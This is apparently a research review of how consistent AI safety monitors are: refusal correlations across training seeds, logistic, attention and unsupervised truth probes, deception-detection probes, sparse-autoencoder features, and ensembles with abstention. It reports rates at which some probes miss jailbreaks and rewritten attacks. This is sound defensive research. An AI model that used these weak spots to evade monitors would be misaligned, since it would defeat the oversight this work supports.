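Those rates are noisy. If a model would answer a prompt half the time, the rate from 20 attempts has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

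corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_a ρ_b).

Here r is the observed correlation between models *a* and *b*, and each ρ is a reliability, the correlation we would expect between one model's measured rates and a fresh set of measurements of the same model. To estimate each reliability, they split a model's 20 answers per prompt into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones and calculated the correlation c between the two sets of rates. Ten answers give noisier rates than 20, so they adjusted c to 2c/(1 + c). For example, if the halves correlate at 0.90 in both models, each reliability is 0.947, and an observed correlation of 0.90 between the models becomes 0.95.

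The corrected correlations, averaged over datasets, were:

| What differs between the two models | Correlation of non-refusal rates |
|---|---|
| Seed of the safety training | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and pretraining data | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 datasets. On the main dataset, the gap between the first two kinds of pair was 0.171 for models with 1 billion parameters, 0.211 with 300 million and 0.204 with 150 million, so there is no clear sign that it disappears as models get larger within this range. The gap was also about the same when Chang and colleagues used different safety examples in the first stage of safety training.

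The figure of 0.811 overstates how similar the models are on difficult prompts, because almost any safety-trained model refuses the most obviously harmful requests, and this raises every correlation. Chang and colleagues took 1,212 prompts built from recurring parts, estimated how much each part affected each model, and subtracted those effects. The gap in correlation between models that share a pretraining run and models that share only its data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

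WildGuard's mistakes are a more serious concern, because models from the same pretraining run write similar answers. WildGuard may make the same mistakes on both and inflate their correlation. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, whereas an audit of its labels suggested 27.8%. To check for inflation, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them. On their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher for models from the same run than for other pairs, compared with 0.203 higher on WildGuard's labels for the same answers. The effect is therefore probably real but may be somewhat smaller than the main figures. The interval around 0.156 is also wide (0.036 to 0.294).

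### Repeating a pretraining run from its own seed

A developer might hope to recreate a lost base model from its recorded pretraining seed. Chang and colleagues tried this by repeating one pretraining run twice on their own hardware, with the same data order and identical starting weights. Including the original, this gave three runs from one seed.

After identical safety training, the three pairs with the same seed correlated at 0.839, 0.842 and 0.851, an average of 0.844. On this dataset, models from different seeds correlated at 0.814, and models that shared pretrained weights correlated at 0.985. Repeating the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between different seeds and shared weights. On harmless prompts it didn't help, as the average correlation was 0.819 for the same seed and 0.851 for different seeds.

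The cause is the instability that Summers and Dinneen found in image classifiers. In short test runs with identical settings, most weights differed by a few parts in a million after the first update. By the end of pretraining, the first full rerun was 94% as far from the original as a run from a different seed was.

Chang and colleagues also made two partial reruns. One used the original's starting weights with another run's data order, and the other used the reverse combination. Models that shared only the starting weights correlated at 0.822, as did models that shared only the data order, and models that shared neither correlated at 0.823. All the reruns copied or mixed the same few base models, so these correlations could differ somewhat with others. Still, a company that wants to preserve a model's pattern of refusals should archive the weights themselves, because the seed and the code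 are not enough.

Few researchers have the computing power to rerun pretraining. One rerun took about 745 GPU-hours, while safety training took about 30 for one model. For models with 7 billion parameters, Chang and colleagues cite a figure of about 15,000 hours per run on an older type of GPU.

### How often a model refuses and which prompts it refuses

The fine-tuning seed can still matter despite a correlation of 0.984. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small chat models on ordinary instructions with the safety-related questions removed. They repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds and measured the share of 440 unsafe instructions that the model carried out, as judged by another language model. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through the data, this harmfulness score ranged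 from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 instructions.

The models chose their words at random in this test, so part of the range is sampling noise. With 440 instructions and an average near 0.78, the noise in each model's score has a standard deviation of at most 0.02, and five equally harmful models would on average show a range of at most 0.046. Sampling noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain a range of 0.09, though it is a more plausible explanation because this was the widest range among many comparisons.

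The two findings are compatible because a correlation ignores shifts that affect every prompt equally. If one model's non-refusal rate is 5 percentage points higher than another's on every prompt, their rates correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues also attributed 49% of the variance between models in overall non-refusal rate to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the seed of the safety training, with wide intervals around all three. So the pretraining data had little influence on which prompts a model refused but a considerable influence on how many.

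The training data also differed. Fraser and colleagues used 14,624 examples, none of them about safety, so the data did not teach the five runs to refuse the same requests. Chang and colleagues used 866,138 examples in the first stage alone, including many that taught the model when to refuse. A monitor's training data covers safety, as Chang and colleagues' did, but is often closer in size to Fraser and colleagues'. For instance, Gomez and colleagues fine-tuned toxicity classifiers on 4,601 examples.

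A new threshold can correct a shift in the overall rate at which a monitor flags cases, but no threshold will restore the old verdicts if the new monitor ranks the cases differently.

### From refusals to monitors

Chang and colleagues compared only chat models, the kind of system that a monitor watches. Applying their result to monitors requires an argument with three premises.

1. Which harmful prompts a safety-trained chat model refuses depends much more on its pretraining run than on the seed of its safety training.
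2. A monitor also depends on a pretraining run, because a fine-tuned classifier starts from the base model's weights and a probe reads a base model's activations.
3. Whatever makes refusals differ between pretraining runs also makes monitors' verdicts differ, and by a similar amount.

If all three are true, switching to a new base model will change many more of a monitor's verdicts than retraining on the old one, even if the pretraining data stay the same.

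The first premise is well supported for models from one family with up to 1 billion parameters. The second is true by construction. The third is untested, because none of these experiments compared the verdicts of guard models built on different pretraining runs.

One reason to doubt the third premise is that recognising a request as harmful is different from refusing it. Chang and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the two separately, so a chat model might recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway. Two base models could therefore recognise the same harms even if safety training connected that recognition to refusal differently in each. Monitors built on them would then agree more often than the chat models do.

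Another reason for doubt is that the fine-tuning seed seems to matter more in classifiers than in the chat models, where changing the seed of the safety training hardly mattered. Chang and colleagues cite Zhong and colleagues (2021), who found that a new pretraining seed added less disagreement than a new fine-tuning seed in classifiers fine-tuned from BERT. *Helping or Herding?* reports the same pattern in reward models choosing between two responses, where a new fine-tuning seed alone gave 10 to 14% disagreement and a new pretraining run added another 5 to 11 percentage points.

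This may be because fine-tuning a classifier usually involves more randomness and less data. A BERT classifier has a new head with random weights and usually trains with dropout, while the safety training of the 150 models used neither. The measurements also differ, since a tiny change in score can flip a choice between two nearly equal responses but would barely affect a correlation. So for many monitors, the fine-tuning seed probably matters more than 0.984 suggests, and the base model adds further disagreement.

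How much a lower correlation between monitors matters depends on the flag rate. Suppose two monitors have normally distributed scores and each flags its top 1% of cases. If their scores correlate at 0.984, each monitor flags about 80% of the cases the other flags. At 0.811, the overlap is only about 40%. These overlaps are calculated, not measured.

Researchers could test the third premise with existing models, for example by fine-tuning each of the 25 MultiBERTs as a guard model four times, with a different seed each time. That would give 100 monitors, with 150 pairs that share a base model and 4,800 that don't. By the formula above, the difference in average churn between the two kinds of pair estimates 2 Var(q_B), averaged over cases.

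The 4,800 pairs would still come from only 25 pretraining runs. Sellam and colleagues propose estimating the uncertainty in such cases with the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples the pretraining runs as well as the test cases. It would need a small change to work for churn, because a pretraining run drawn twice must not count as two different base models.

BERT-Base is much smaller than most current guard models, so an answer obtained with it might not apply to them. The DataDecide models have 1 billion parameters, slightly more than the base model of HaloGuard 2.0, but there are only three pretraining runs per dataset, so the estimate for any one dataset would be rough. Researchers would have to pool results from many datasets to get a reliable estimate.

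## Probes that read a model's activations

A probe reads the activations of a frozen base model, so if the base model stays the same, only the probe's own weights can vary between training runs. How much they vary depends on the type of probe. Some probes have a single best set of weights, which training can reach from any starting point. Others have many sets of weights that fit the training data about equally well, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches.

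### Probes with a single solution

The simplest common probe is logistic regression. Let xᵢ be the activation vector for training case i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the case is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. Training looks for the weights w that minimise

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + λ‖w‖².

The sum is small when unsafe cases get high scores and safe cases get low ones. The term λ‖w‖² is a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation. (A developer can include a constant by adding an activation that always equals 1.)

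Only one set of weights minimises L. The sum is convex, so its value at the midpoint between two weight vectors w₁ and w₂ is at most the average of its values at w₁ and w₂. The penalty at the midpoint is lower than the average of its values at w₁ and w₂ by λ‖w₁ − w₂‖²/4. If two different probes both had the lowest possible loss, the probe halfway between them would have an even lower loss, which is impossible.

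So if the training data stay the same and training runs to full convergence, neither the starting weights nor the order of the examples can affect the verdicts. If training stops early, two runs that each end within δ of the lowest possible loss have weight vectors at most 2√(δ/λ) apart, which is 0.02 when λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.000001.

Without the penalty, part of the random starting weights can remain in w permanently. Each step of plain gradient descent adds a weighted sum of the training activations to w, so it never changes the part of w perpendicular to all of them. With 400 training cases and 4,096 activations per case, w keeps its starting value in at least 3,696 directions. The penalty shrinks this part gradually, multiplying it by 1 − 2ηλ at each update, where η is the step size. If η is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, about 14% of it remains after 1,000 updates. A developer who wants a reproducible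 logistic probe therefore needs both a penalty and enough training.

### Probes with many solutions

More elaborate probes don't have this guarantee. Suppose a probe scores a request by the largest value of v·x over all its tokens. Suppose also that every harmful request in the training data contains a token naming a hacking tool, with activations (1, 0), and a token naming a target, with activations (0, 1). All other tokens, including all those in harmless requests, have activations (0, 0).

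The score of a harmful request is then the larger of v₁ and v₂. Training raises only the larger weight, because a small change in the other one doesn't affect the score. If v starts at (0.02, 0.01), v₁ grows and the probe learns to recognise tools. If v starts at (0.01, 0.02), v₂ grows and the probe learns to recognise targets. Both probes fit the training data equally well, but only the first flags a new request that names a tool and no target.

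A regularised logistic probe on the average activations has only one solution here. Swapping the two coordinates leaves its training data unchanged, so that solution must give tools and targets equal weight.

The MultiMax probe that Kramár and colleagues developed for Gemini takes a maximum of this kind in each of several "heads" and adds the results. Different heads may learn different clues, and how many learn each one depends on the probe's starting weights. An attention probe replaces the maximum with a weighted average over tokens. Tokens with more weight influence the next update more, so a small early advantage can grow in the same way. Probes that pass the activations through a small neural network also have many solutions.

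Kramár and colleagues tried 100 seeds for each type of probe, and the results varied widely, particularly for non-linear probes. They measured performance by a weighted average of error rates on test data that was deliberately different from the validation data. Choosing the seed with the lowest validation error, rather than the median seed, reduced the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, and by 0.3 points for the median architecture. The best seed on the test data was often much better than the chosen one, so validation error was a poor guide to which seed would do best.

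The choice of architecture mattered more than the choice of seed. At the median seed, the test error was 6.4% for a linear probe that averages over tokens and 2.5% for the best architecture. The paper describes this improvement as over 13 times larger than the gain from choosing a seed, but that figure uses the median gain from seed choice, 0.3 points. The improvement is about five times larger than the average gain, 0.8 points.

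Even the linear probe seems to have depended slightly on its starting point, since its test error was 6.2% with the chosen seed. It was trained for 1,000 updates, which may have been too few for it to converge fully.

These figures compare error rates, but probes with similar error rates can give very different verdicts. Two of the best probes in the study had almost identical overall test errors, at 2.64% and 2.53%. The first looks for the most suspicious stretch of ten tokens. The second came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and improves a program. The ten-token probe missed 2.4% of a set of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), while the AlphaEvolve probe missed 11.3%. On attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories, the ten-token probe did worse, missing 42.5% compared with 27.6%.

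Churn can't be smaller than the difference between two probes' error rates, so these probes gave opposite verdicts on at least 9% of the jailbreaks and 15% of the rewritten attacks. They differed in architecture as well as seed. Counting the disagreements among the 100 runs of each architecture would show how much the seed contributes.

### Truth probes trained without labels

Some developers want a probe that detects whether a model internally represents a statement as true, even on questions where no person can supply the label. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, tries to learn this from unlabelled pairs of opposite statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For each pair, let x⁺ be the activations for the "yes" version and x⁻ those for the "no" version. The developer first standardises the two sets separately, so that the probe can't simply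 detect the word "yes". The probe outputs p(x) = σ(θ·x + b), and training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ { [1 − p(xᵢ⁺) − p(xᵢ⁻)]² + min(p(xᵢ⁺), p(xᵢ⁻))² }.

The squared bracket is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as those of a statement and its negation should. The second term keeps the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5. The formula does not depend on which statements are true, so a probe can satisfy it by tracking any property that reverses when the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

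Suppose there are four medical questions and two activations. The first activation is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 1 if the statement is good news for the patient and −1 if it is bad news. The "no" version of each question has the opposite signs. For simplicity, b = 0 and θ has a fixed length of 5.

| Question | Activations for "yes" | Answer with θ = (5, 0) | Answer with θ = (0, 5) |
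|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | yes | yes |
| 2 | (1, −1) | yes | no |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | no | yes |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | no | no |

The truth probe and the good-news probe have exactly the same loss, 0.000045, but disagree on half the questions. Halfway between them, the loss rises to 0.125, so training settles on whichever direction is closer to its starting point. Reversing the truth probe to (−5, 0) gives the same loss but the wrong answer to every question. Logistic regression trained on truth labels with λ = 0.03 would reach weights of about (2, 0) from any starting point.

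In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) measured how much CCS probes differ in practice. They trained 20 probes for each of several language models and datasets, apparently from different starting points, and compared the directions of the probes' weight vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was 0.78 overall and ranged from 0.53 for GPT-Neo to 0.88 for one part of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model.

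These similarities roughly indicate how often two probes would disagree. A CCS probe outputs "yes" or "no" depending on the sign of θ·(x⁺ − x⁻). If the differences x⁺ − x⁻ are spread evenly in all directions, two probes whose weight vectors form an angle α disagree on a fraction α/180° of questions. A similarity of 0.78 corresponds to an angle of 39° and 22% disagreement, and a similarity of 0.53 to 58° and 32%. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true figures could be quite different. Fry and colleagues suggest measuring agreement on test questions as future work.

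Accuracy wouldn't identify the right direction either. The main direction of variation in x⁺ − x⁻, found by principal component analysis, was 73% accurate on average, against 71% for CCS, while supervised probes reached 87%. Yet the principal component's cosine similarity to the CCS probes averaged only 0.17, so the two unsupervised methods found nearly perpendicular directions. This is a serious weakness in a monitor that has to work without human labels, because a developer couldn't tell which of several disagreeing probes tracks truth.

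### Changes to the training examples

Even when training has a unique solution, that solution depends on the training set. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* shows how much the developer's choice of training data can matter. In that study, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 regularised logistic probes to detect deception in Gemma 2 9B, a Google chat model. Each training example pairs a factual statement with an instruction to pretend to be either honest or deceptive. The probe learns to identify from the activations which instruction the model received.

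They varied the wording of the instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens, then calculated how much of the variance in AUC each explained. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The wording explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, the wording explained 71.0%.

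The study did not include the seed as a factor, so it doesn't measure how much retraining alone would change a probe. All the shares add up to 100%, so the unexplained 23.6% also includes interactions between factors, such as an instruction that works well only at one layer, and can't be attributed to random variation in training alone. If training converges, the starting weights should have almost no effect on a probe trained with regularised logistic regression.

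Chance can affect which instruction is chosen, though. Natarajan and colleagues repeatedly split each set of test cases in half at random and picked the best of 16 probes on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half only 45% of the time. A developer who repeats the selection with new test cases may therefore deploy a probe trained on different instructions. Such probes can rank cases quite differently. The scores from one group of six probes, trained on instructions about bluffing, concealment and similar behaviour, had an average correlation of only 0.53.

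The choice of training examples matters most when there are few of them. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2025), Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam or dishonesty from as few as one positive example. For each setting on their two main models, they used ten seeds to reshuffle the split between training and test data. With one to ten positive examples, adding many negative examples raised average AUC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. The paper's text doesn't state how much results varied across the ten splits, so "reliable" in the title describes average performance more than agreement between probes.

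For the logistic probes, the ten seeds measure only the effect of the data, because each split has a single solution whatever the starting weights. For the attention probes, both the data and the starting weights can change the result.

A simplified model shows why a handful of examples can produce unstable probes. Suppose a probe's direction is the average positive activation minus the average negative one, and there are so many negatives that their average is effectively fixed. Let R be the squared distance between the true class averages, divided by the total variance within the positive class. Two probes trained on separate samples of k positives then have a cosine similarity of about

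kR / (kR + 1).

If R is 1, the similarity is 0.5 with one positive example, 0.91 with ten and 0.99 with 100. If a developer has found only one or two real cases of a model deceiving its users, the probe will probably depend heavily on which cases those were.

### Changes to the activations after training

A probe's verdict can also change without retraining if the base model's activations change, as in Khatri's experiment with batch size and numerical precision. His 768 probes read activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. A third used logistic regression, and the rest were neural networks with one or three hidden layers.

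The table separates cases where the two runs of the base model produced the same text from cases where their texts diverged.

| Where the probe reads | Verdicts changed, all cases | Same text | Diverging text | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
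| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

The probes were very stable on identical text wherever they read, so most of the later changes came from differences in wording. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, changing the batch size changed the first generated word in 2.1% of cases, and by the 20th token the two runs were on different words in 25% of cases. A developer can avoid these changes by using software whose results don't depend on batch size, or by feeding the finished text back through the model under fixed settings before applying the probe.

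Verdicts changed in both directions about equally often. At the 20th token, 6,671 changed one way and 6,813 the other, so accuracy barely moved. Khatri recommends comparing verdicts case by case because differences in accuracy understated the changes by a factor of two to nine.

Khatri's retraining with the same seed reproduced every accuracy and F1 score, which for the neural probes means that training reached the same one of many possible solutions. He did not try another seed, which might have changed even his logistic probes, because training stopped once the validation error stopped improving rather than continuing to full convergence. Testing other seeds would take little compute, since the activations are already stored.

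Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a much more alarming result in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained logistic regression to detect toxic comments from embeddings, which are activation vectors that summarise a text, and scaled each embedding to length 1. They then added noise to the test embeddings to imitate an update of the base model, without retraining the classifier. At a noise level of σ = 0.02, which they describe as a change of 2% or a rotation of about 1 degree, AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. Many of the wrong verdicts still came with high confidence.

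Khatri's rounding noise was also around 1% of the length of the activation vector, and it changed almost no verdicts. The two results seem to conflict, but the perturbations are very different in size. In the formula that Sahoo and colleagues give for Gaussian noise, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. Their smaller embeddings have 896 coordinates, so the length of the noise vector is about

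0.02 × √896 = 0.60.

That shift is 60% as long as the embedding and rotates it by about 31 degrees. The paper's explanation of the collapse also assumes that each of the 896 coordinates contributes independent noise.

| Perturbation | Length relative to the vector | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| New batch size in bfloat16 (Khatri) | 0.005 to 0.013 | 0.14% of verdicts changed at the end of the prompt |
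| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.01 (Sahoo and colleagues) | 0.30 | AUC fell by less than 5% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.02 (Sahoo and colleagues) | 0.60 | AUC close to 0.5 |

The studies' results are compatible when noise is measured this way. The toxicity classifier worked well with noise more than 20 times larger than the rounding noise, but failed when the noise was even larger.

Khatri's noise came from rounding errors, which are roughly proportional to the numbers being rounded, so it was largest in the directions where the activations varied most. Sahoo and colleagues instead added equal noise in every direction, including those where real embeddings hardly vary. Their classifier divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which magnifies noise in coordinates that vary little.

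Size and structure still don't fully explain a fall in AUC to 0.5. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that at σ = 0.02 the noise in the classifier's score is about as strong as the signal. If the scores are normally distributed, that should reduce an AUC of 0.85 only to about 0.75. The researchers also report a collapse after adding the same vector to every embedding, but a fixed vector shifts all the scores by nearly the same amount, so it should hardly affect their ranking or the AUC. Another team should replicate the experiment before developers rely on 0.02 as a danger level.

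A new base model would rearrange the activations systematically, unlike either kind of noise. Suppose the new model's activations were an exact rotation of the old ones, so that x becomes Rx. The old probe would compute w·Rx and could fail completely. But a logistic probe retrained with the same penalty would find the weights Rw, and since Rw·Rx = w·x, it would give every case its old score. This assumes that the developer doesn't rescale each coordinate separately. An old probe's failure on new activations is therefore weak evidence about whether a retrained probe would reproduce its original verdicts. Sahoo and colleagues' advice to retrain after every model update is sound, but their experiment doesn't measure how many verdicts retraining would change.

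### Monitors built on sparse-autoencoder features

Some monitors don't read the activations directly. They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to write each activation vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The hope is that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as malware or flattery. Training minimises

‖x − Dz(x)‖²,

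averaged over many activation vectors x. The columns of D are the features, and z(x) gives the strength of each feature, with at most k of them active at once. Because D and z are learned together, this problem has many solutions, and the SAE's seed adds a source of chance before anyone trains a monitor.

Researchers compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by looking for pairs of features, one from each SAE, that point in nearly the same direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that SAEs trained with different seeds share some features, which usually respond to similar text in both. The rest are "orphans", whose closest match in the other SAE usually has an unrelated meaning.

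Many features recur when the size of the dictionary or the training data changes. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on two text-embedding models, neither of which was a safety monitor. They counted two features as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every one of five larger dictionaries. Between pairs of SAEs trained on different selections of text, 26 to 59% of features matched. Neither comparison changed only the seed, so these figures don't show how many features would recur if everything else stayed the same.

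Peng and colleagues argue that an SAE learns the most common concepts first and that larger dictionaries add rarer ones. When they compared SAEs of different sizes, common features were more likely to have a match. This is a problem for monitors because the concepts they need to detect are often rare in the training text.

These percentages also depend on how researchers define a match. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 allows matched directions to be about 45 degrees apart. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a looser and a stricter count. The looser count accepts any feature with a sufficiently similar partner, even if several features share that partner. The stricter count requires a one-to-one match in both the directions that detect a feature and those that reconstruct it. Similar directions may still affect the model differently, so *Carrying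 Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also testing whether editing each matched feature changes the model's output in the same way.

When a monitor uses one particular feature, the average reproducibility across the dictionary is a poor guide to whether that feature will reappear in a retrained SAE. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a direct way to estimate this, by training one SAE as a reference and N more with different seeds. If a feature of the reference SAE has a match in X of the others, its estimated probability of reappearing is X/N.

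The more features a monitor relies on, the less likely they are all to reappear after retraining. If a monitor uses five features and each has an independent 90% chance of reappearing, the chance that all five reappear is 59%. If each has a 70% chance, it falls to 17%.

But losing a feature doesn't necessarily change the verdicts. Tyagi and Heimersheim built SAE probes by selecting the 1,024 features that differed most between positive and negative examples and training logistic regression on them. A developer could repeat this selection after retraining the SAE, and the new probe might give nearly the same verdicts using different features. A monitor might instead use a fixed rule, such as "flag the text if feature 4,512 is active". Features are numbered arbitrarily in each SAE, so after retraining, the developer would have to find the corresponding feature, if it still exists, and set a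 new threshold for it.

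## Combining several training runs

A developer who can't remove chance from training can train the monitor several times and use the resulting models together as an ensemble. There are two simple ways to combine their results. Score averaging compares the mean of the models' scores for a case with the threshold. Majority voting compares each model's score with the threshold and adopts the verdict that more than half of the models give.

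Majority voting and averaging can give different answers. If three runs score a transcript at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95 and the threshold for flagging is 0.5, the transcript passes by two votes to one, but its average score of 0.62 is high enough to flag it. Averaging also requires the runs to use the same scale. Reward models don't, because their zero points can move between runs, so a developer would have to standardise each run's scores on a common set of cases before averaging them.

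### How often two ensembles disagree

If a case has vote share p, a majority of n runs (with n odd) flags it with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Two ensembles with no runs in common then disagree with probability 2P(1 − P). For p = 0.7 and five runs, P is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837, which gives a disagreement of 27%.

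| Vote share | Two single runs | Two majorities of 5 | Two majorities of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 43% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 27% | 3.4% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 1.7% | under 0.001% |

When a case's vote share is exactly 0.5, adding more runs doesn't help, because the majority verdict is as random as a single vote. When the share is close to 0.5, voting takes many runs to give a consistent verdict. If 51% of runs would flag a case, a developer needs about 6,800 runs for the majority to flag it 95% of the time.

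Averaging scores can give more reproducible verdicts than voting across the same number of runs, because it uses how far each score lies from the threshold. If the scores for a case are normally distributed and its vote share is 0.7, the verdicts from two separate five-run averages disagree 21% of the time, and those from two 25-run averages disagree 0.9% of the time. This advantage can disappear when the scores are less regular, because one extreme score can shift an average across the threshold but counts as a single vote.

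Most contested cases are less evenly split than this. In the toxicity experiment by Gomez and colleagues, about 14% of the runs dissented on a typical contested sentence. Taking majority votes of five runs would cut disagreement on such a sentence from 24% to about 4%.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, measured the effect of combining small networks trained on credit, medical and image data, none of them safety monitors. One task was to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For 8.7% of people, at least two of 24 single networks trained with different seeds gave different predictions. When 24 ensembles were compared instead, the share of people with any disagreement was 4.5% with five networks in each ensemble, 3.1% with ten and 2.2% with twenty.

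Quadrupling the ensemble from five runs to twenty halved the arbitrariness. We would expect roughly this, because with n runs a case remains in doubt if its vote share is within about 1/√n of one half. If vote shares are spread evenly in that region, four times as many runs leave half as many doubtful cases, though some will remain however many runs are added.

The ensembles mainly improved reproducibility and were hardly more accurate than their members. On data about credit defaults in Taiwan, single networks were 82.0% accurate and ensembles 82.2%. An ensemble of n models takes n times as much training and, unless a single model can be trained to imitate it, n times as much computation for every verdict. For probes, the extra computation per verdict is small because ten probes can use the same activations.

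### Letting the ensemble abstain

Black and colleagues deal with the remaining cases by letting the ensemble abstain. Their selective ensemble counts the votes for the two most popular verdicts and computes the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as lopsided, in either direction. The ensemble gives the majority verdict if this probability is at most α, usually 5%, and abstains otherwise.

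With ten runs, a 9–1 vote passes the test because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only 2.1% of the time. An 8–2 vote fails because a coin would give a split at least that uneven 10.9% of the time. With twenty runs, at least 15 votes must be on one side to pass. Five runs are too few to pass, since a coin would give a unanimous vote 6.25% of the time.

For any case, the probability that a selective ensemble gives a different verdict from most possible training runs is guaranteed to be at most α. To see why, suppose that fewer than half of all runs would flag a transcript. A vote lopsided enough to pass the test in favour of flagging is then less likely than it would be if each vote were a fair coin flip, and the test limits the probability of passing with fair coin flips to α.

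In the experiments, selective ensembles of ten or more networks never gave conflicting answers on any test case in any of the seven datasets. The price was abstention. Ensembles of ten abstained on 2.6 to 5.9% of cases in six of the datasets and ensembles of twenty on 1.4 to 3.6%. On the seventh, a German credit dataset with only 1,000 people, the figures were 29.1 and 16.5%. (The paper also lists zero conflicts for ensembles of five, but these abstained on everything.)

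However, "zero conflicts" counts only cases that both ensembles answered. For a case with a vote share of 0.7, a selective ensemble of ten abstains 85% of the time. Two such ensembles almost never give opposite verdicts, but in 25% of comparisons one answers and the other abstains.

Black and colleagues also prove a limit that treats this as disagreement. If β is the abstention rate, two selective ensembles give different outputs on at most 2(α + β) of cases. With twenty networks on the census data, the limit is 2(0.05 + 0.024), or 14.8%. This is too loose to be very useful, since single networks had an arbitrariness of only 8.7%.

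### What a monitor should do when it abstains

A credit model can leave an application for a person to decide, but a monitor usually has to act at once. The simplest policy is to treat every abstention as a flag. With ten runs, the monitor then passes a transcript only if at least nine runs would pass it. This is again a yes-or-no rule, but it is now least stable for transcripts that about 16% of runs would flag. Two such ensembles disagree on these transcripts 50% of the time, compared with 27% for two single runs. Treating abstentions as passes causes the same instability for transcripts that about 84% of runs would flag.

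So abstaining helps only if there is a third option, such as human review. It is better suited to monitoring agents, whose request to delete a database can wait an hour for a reviewer, than to monitoring chats, where users expect each answer right away.

The amount of human review needed depends on the abstention rate. If a company handles a million conversations a day and its monitor abstains on 2.4% of them, the rate for the census data, reviewers receive 24,000 cases a day. At three minutes each, those cases take 1,200 hours, or 150 people working eight-hour shifts. At an abstention rate of 0.1%, six or seven people would be enough. A monitor's rate could well be lower than the census figure, because most ordinary traffic is far from the threshold.

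Whether review is worth the money depends on what the mistakes cost. Let r be the probability that a case is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful case, F the cost of a false alarm and R the cost of a review that gives the right answer. Review is cheaper than an automatic decision only if

R < min(rM, (1 − r)F).

If a review costs $2 and wrongly blocking a chat answer costs the company 50 cents, blocking all doubtful answers is cheaper than reviewing them. If the decision is whether to suspend an account and either mistake costs $100, a review pays for itself whenever r is between 2% and 98%. The vote share can't be used as r, because an even split among the runs means that the verdict depends on the seed, and a person may still find the case obviously harmful.

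Human reviewers are inconsistent too. The toxicity classifiers tended to disagree more on sentences that had divided human annotators, so two reviewers would probably often differ on the cases an ensemble escalates. An ensemble can also escalate cases from some groups more often than others. With twenty networks, Black and colleagues' ensembles abstained on 3.0% of the men in the census data and 1.3% of the women. A safety monitor might similarly send conversations about some subjects to reviewers more often than others, and a company should check for this before it relies on abstention.

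### Why models that averaging cannot improve must agree

Averaging helps only to the extent that the runs differ, and for squared error this relation is exact. Let f₁(x) and f₂(x) be two models' scores for a case with label y, and let f̄ be their average. Write the errors as r₁ = f₁(x) − y and r₂ = f₂(x) − y. The label cancels when we subtract one from the other, so the difference between the scores is r₁ − r₂. By ordinary algebra,

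(r₁ − r₂)² = 2r₁² + 2r₂² − (r₁ + r₂)².

The error of the average is (r₁ + r₂)/2, so the last term is four times its square. Taking the mean over all cases gives

D = 2(MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂)) − 4 MSE(f̄),

where MSE is the mean squared error and D is the mean squared difference between the two models' scores. For a single harmful transcript with y = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, and the average score of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. The right-hand side is 0.52 − 0.36 = 0.16, which is the square of the 0.4 between the scores.

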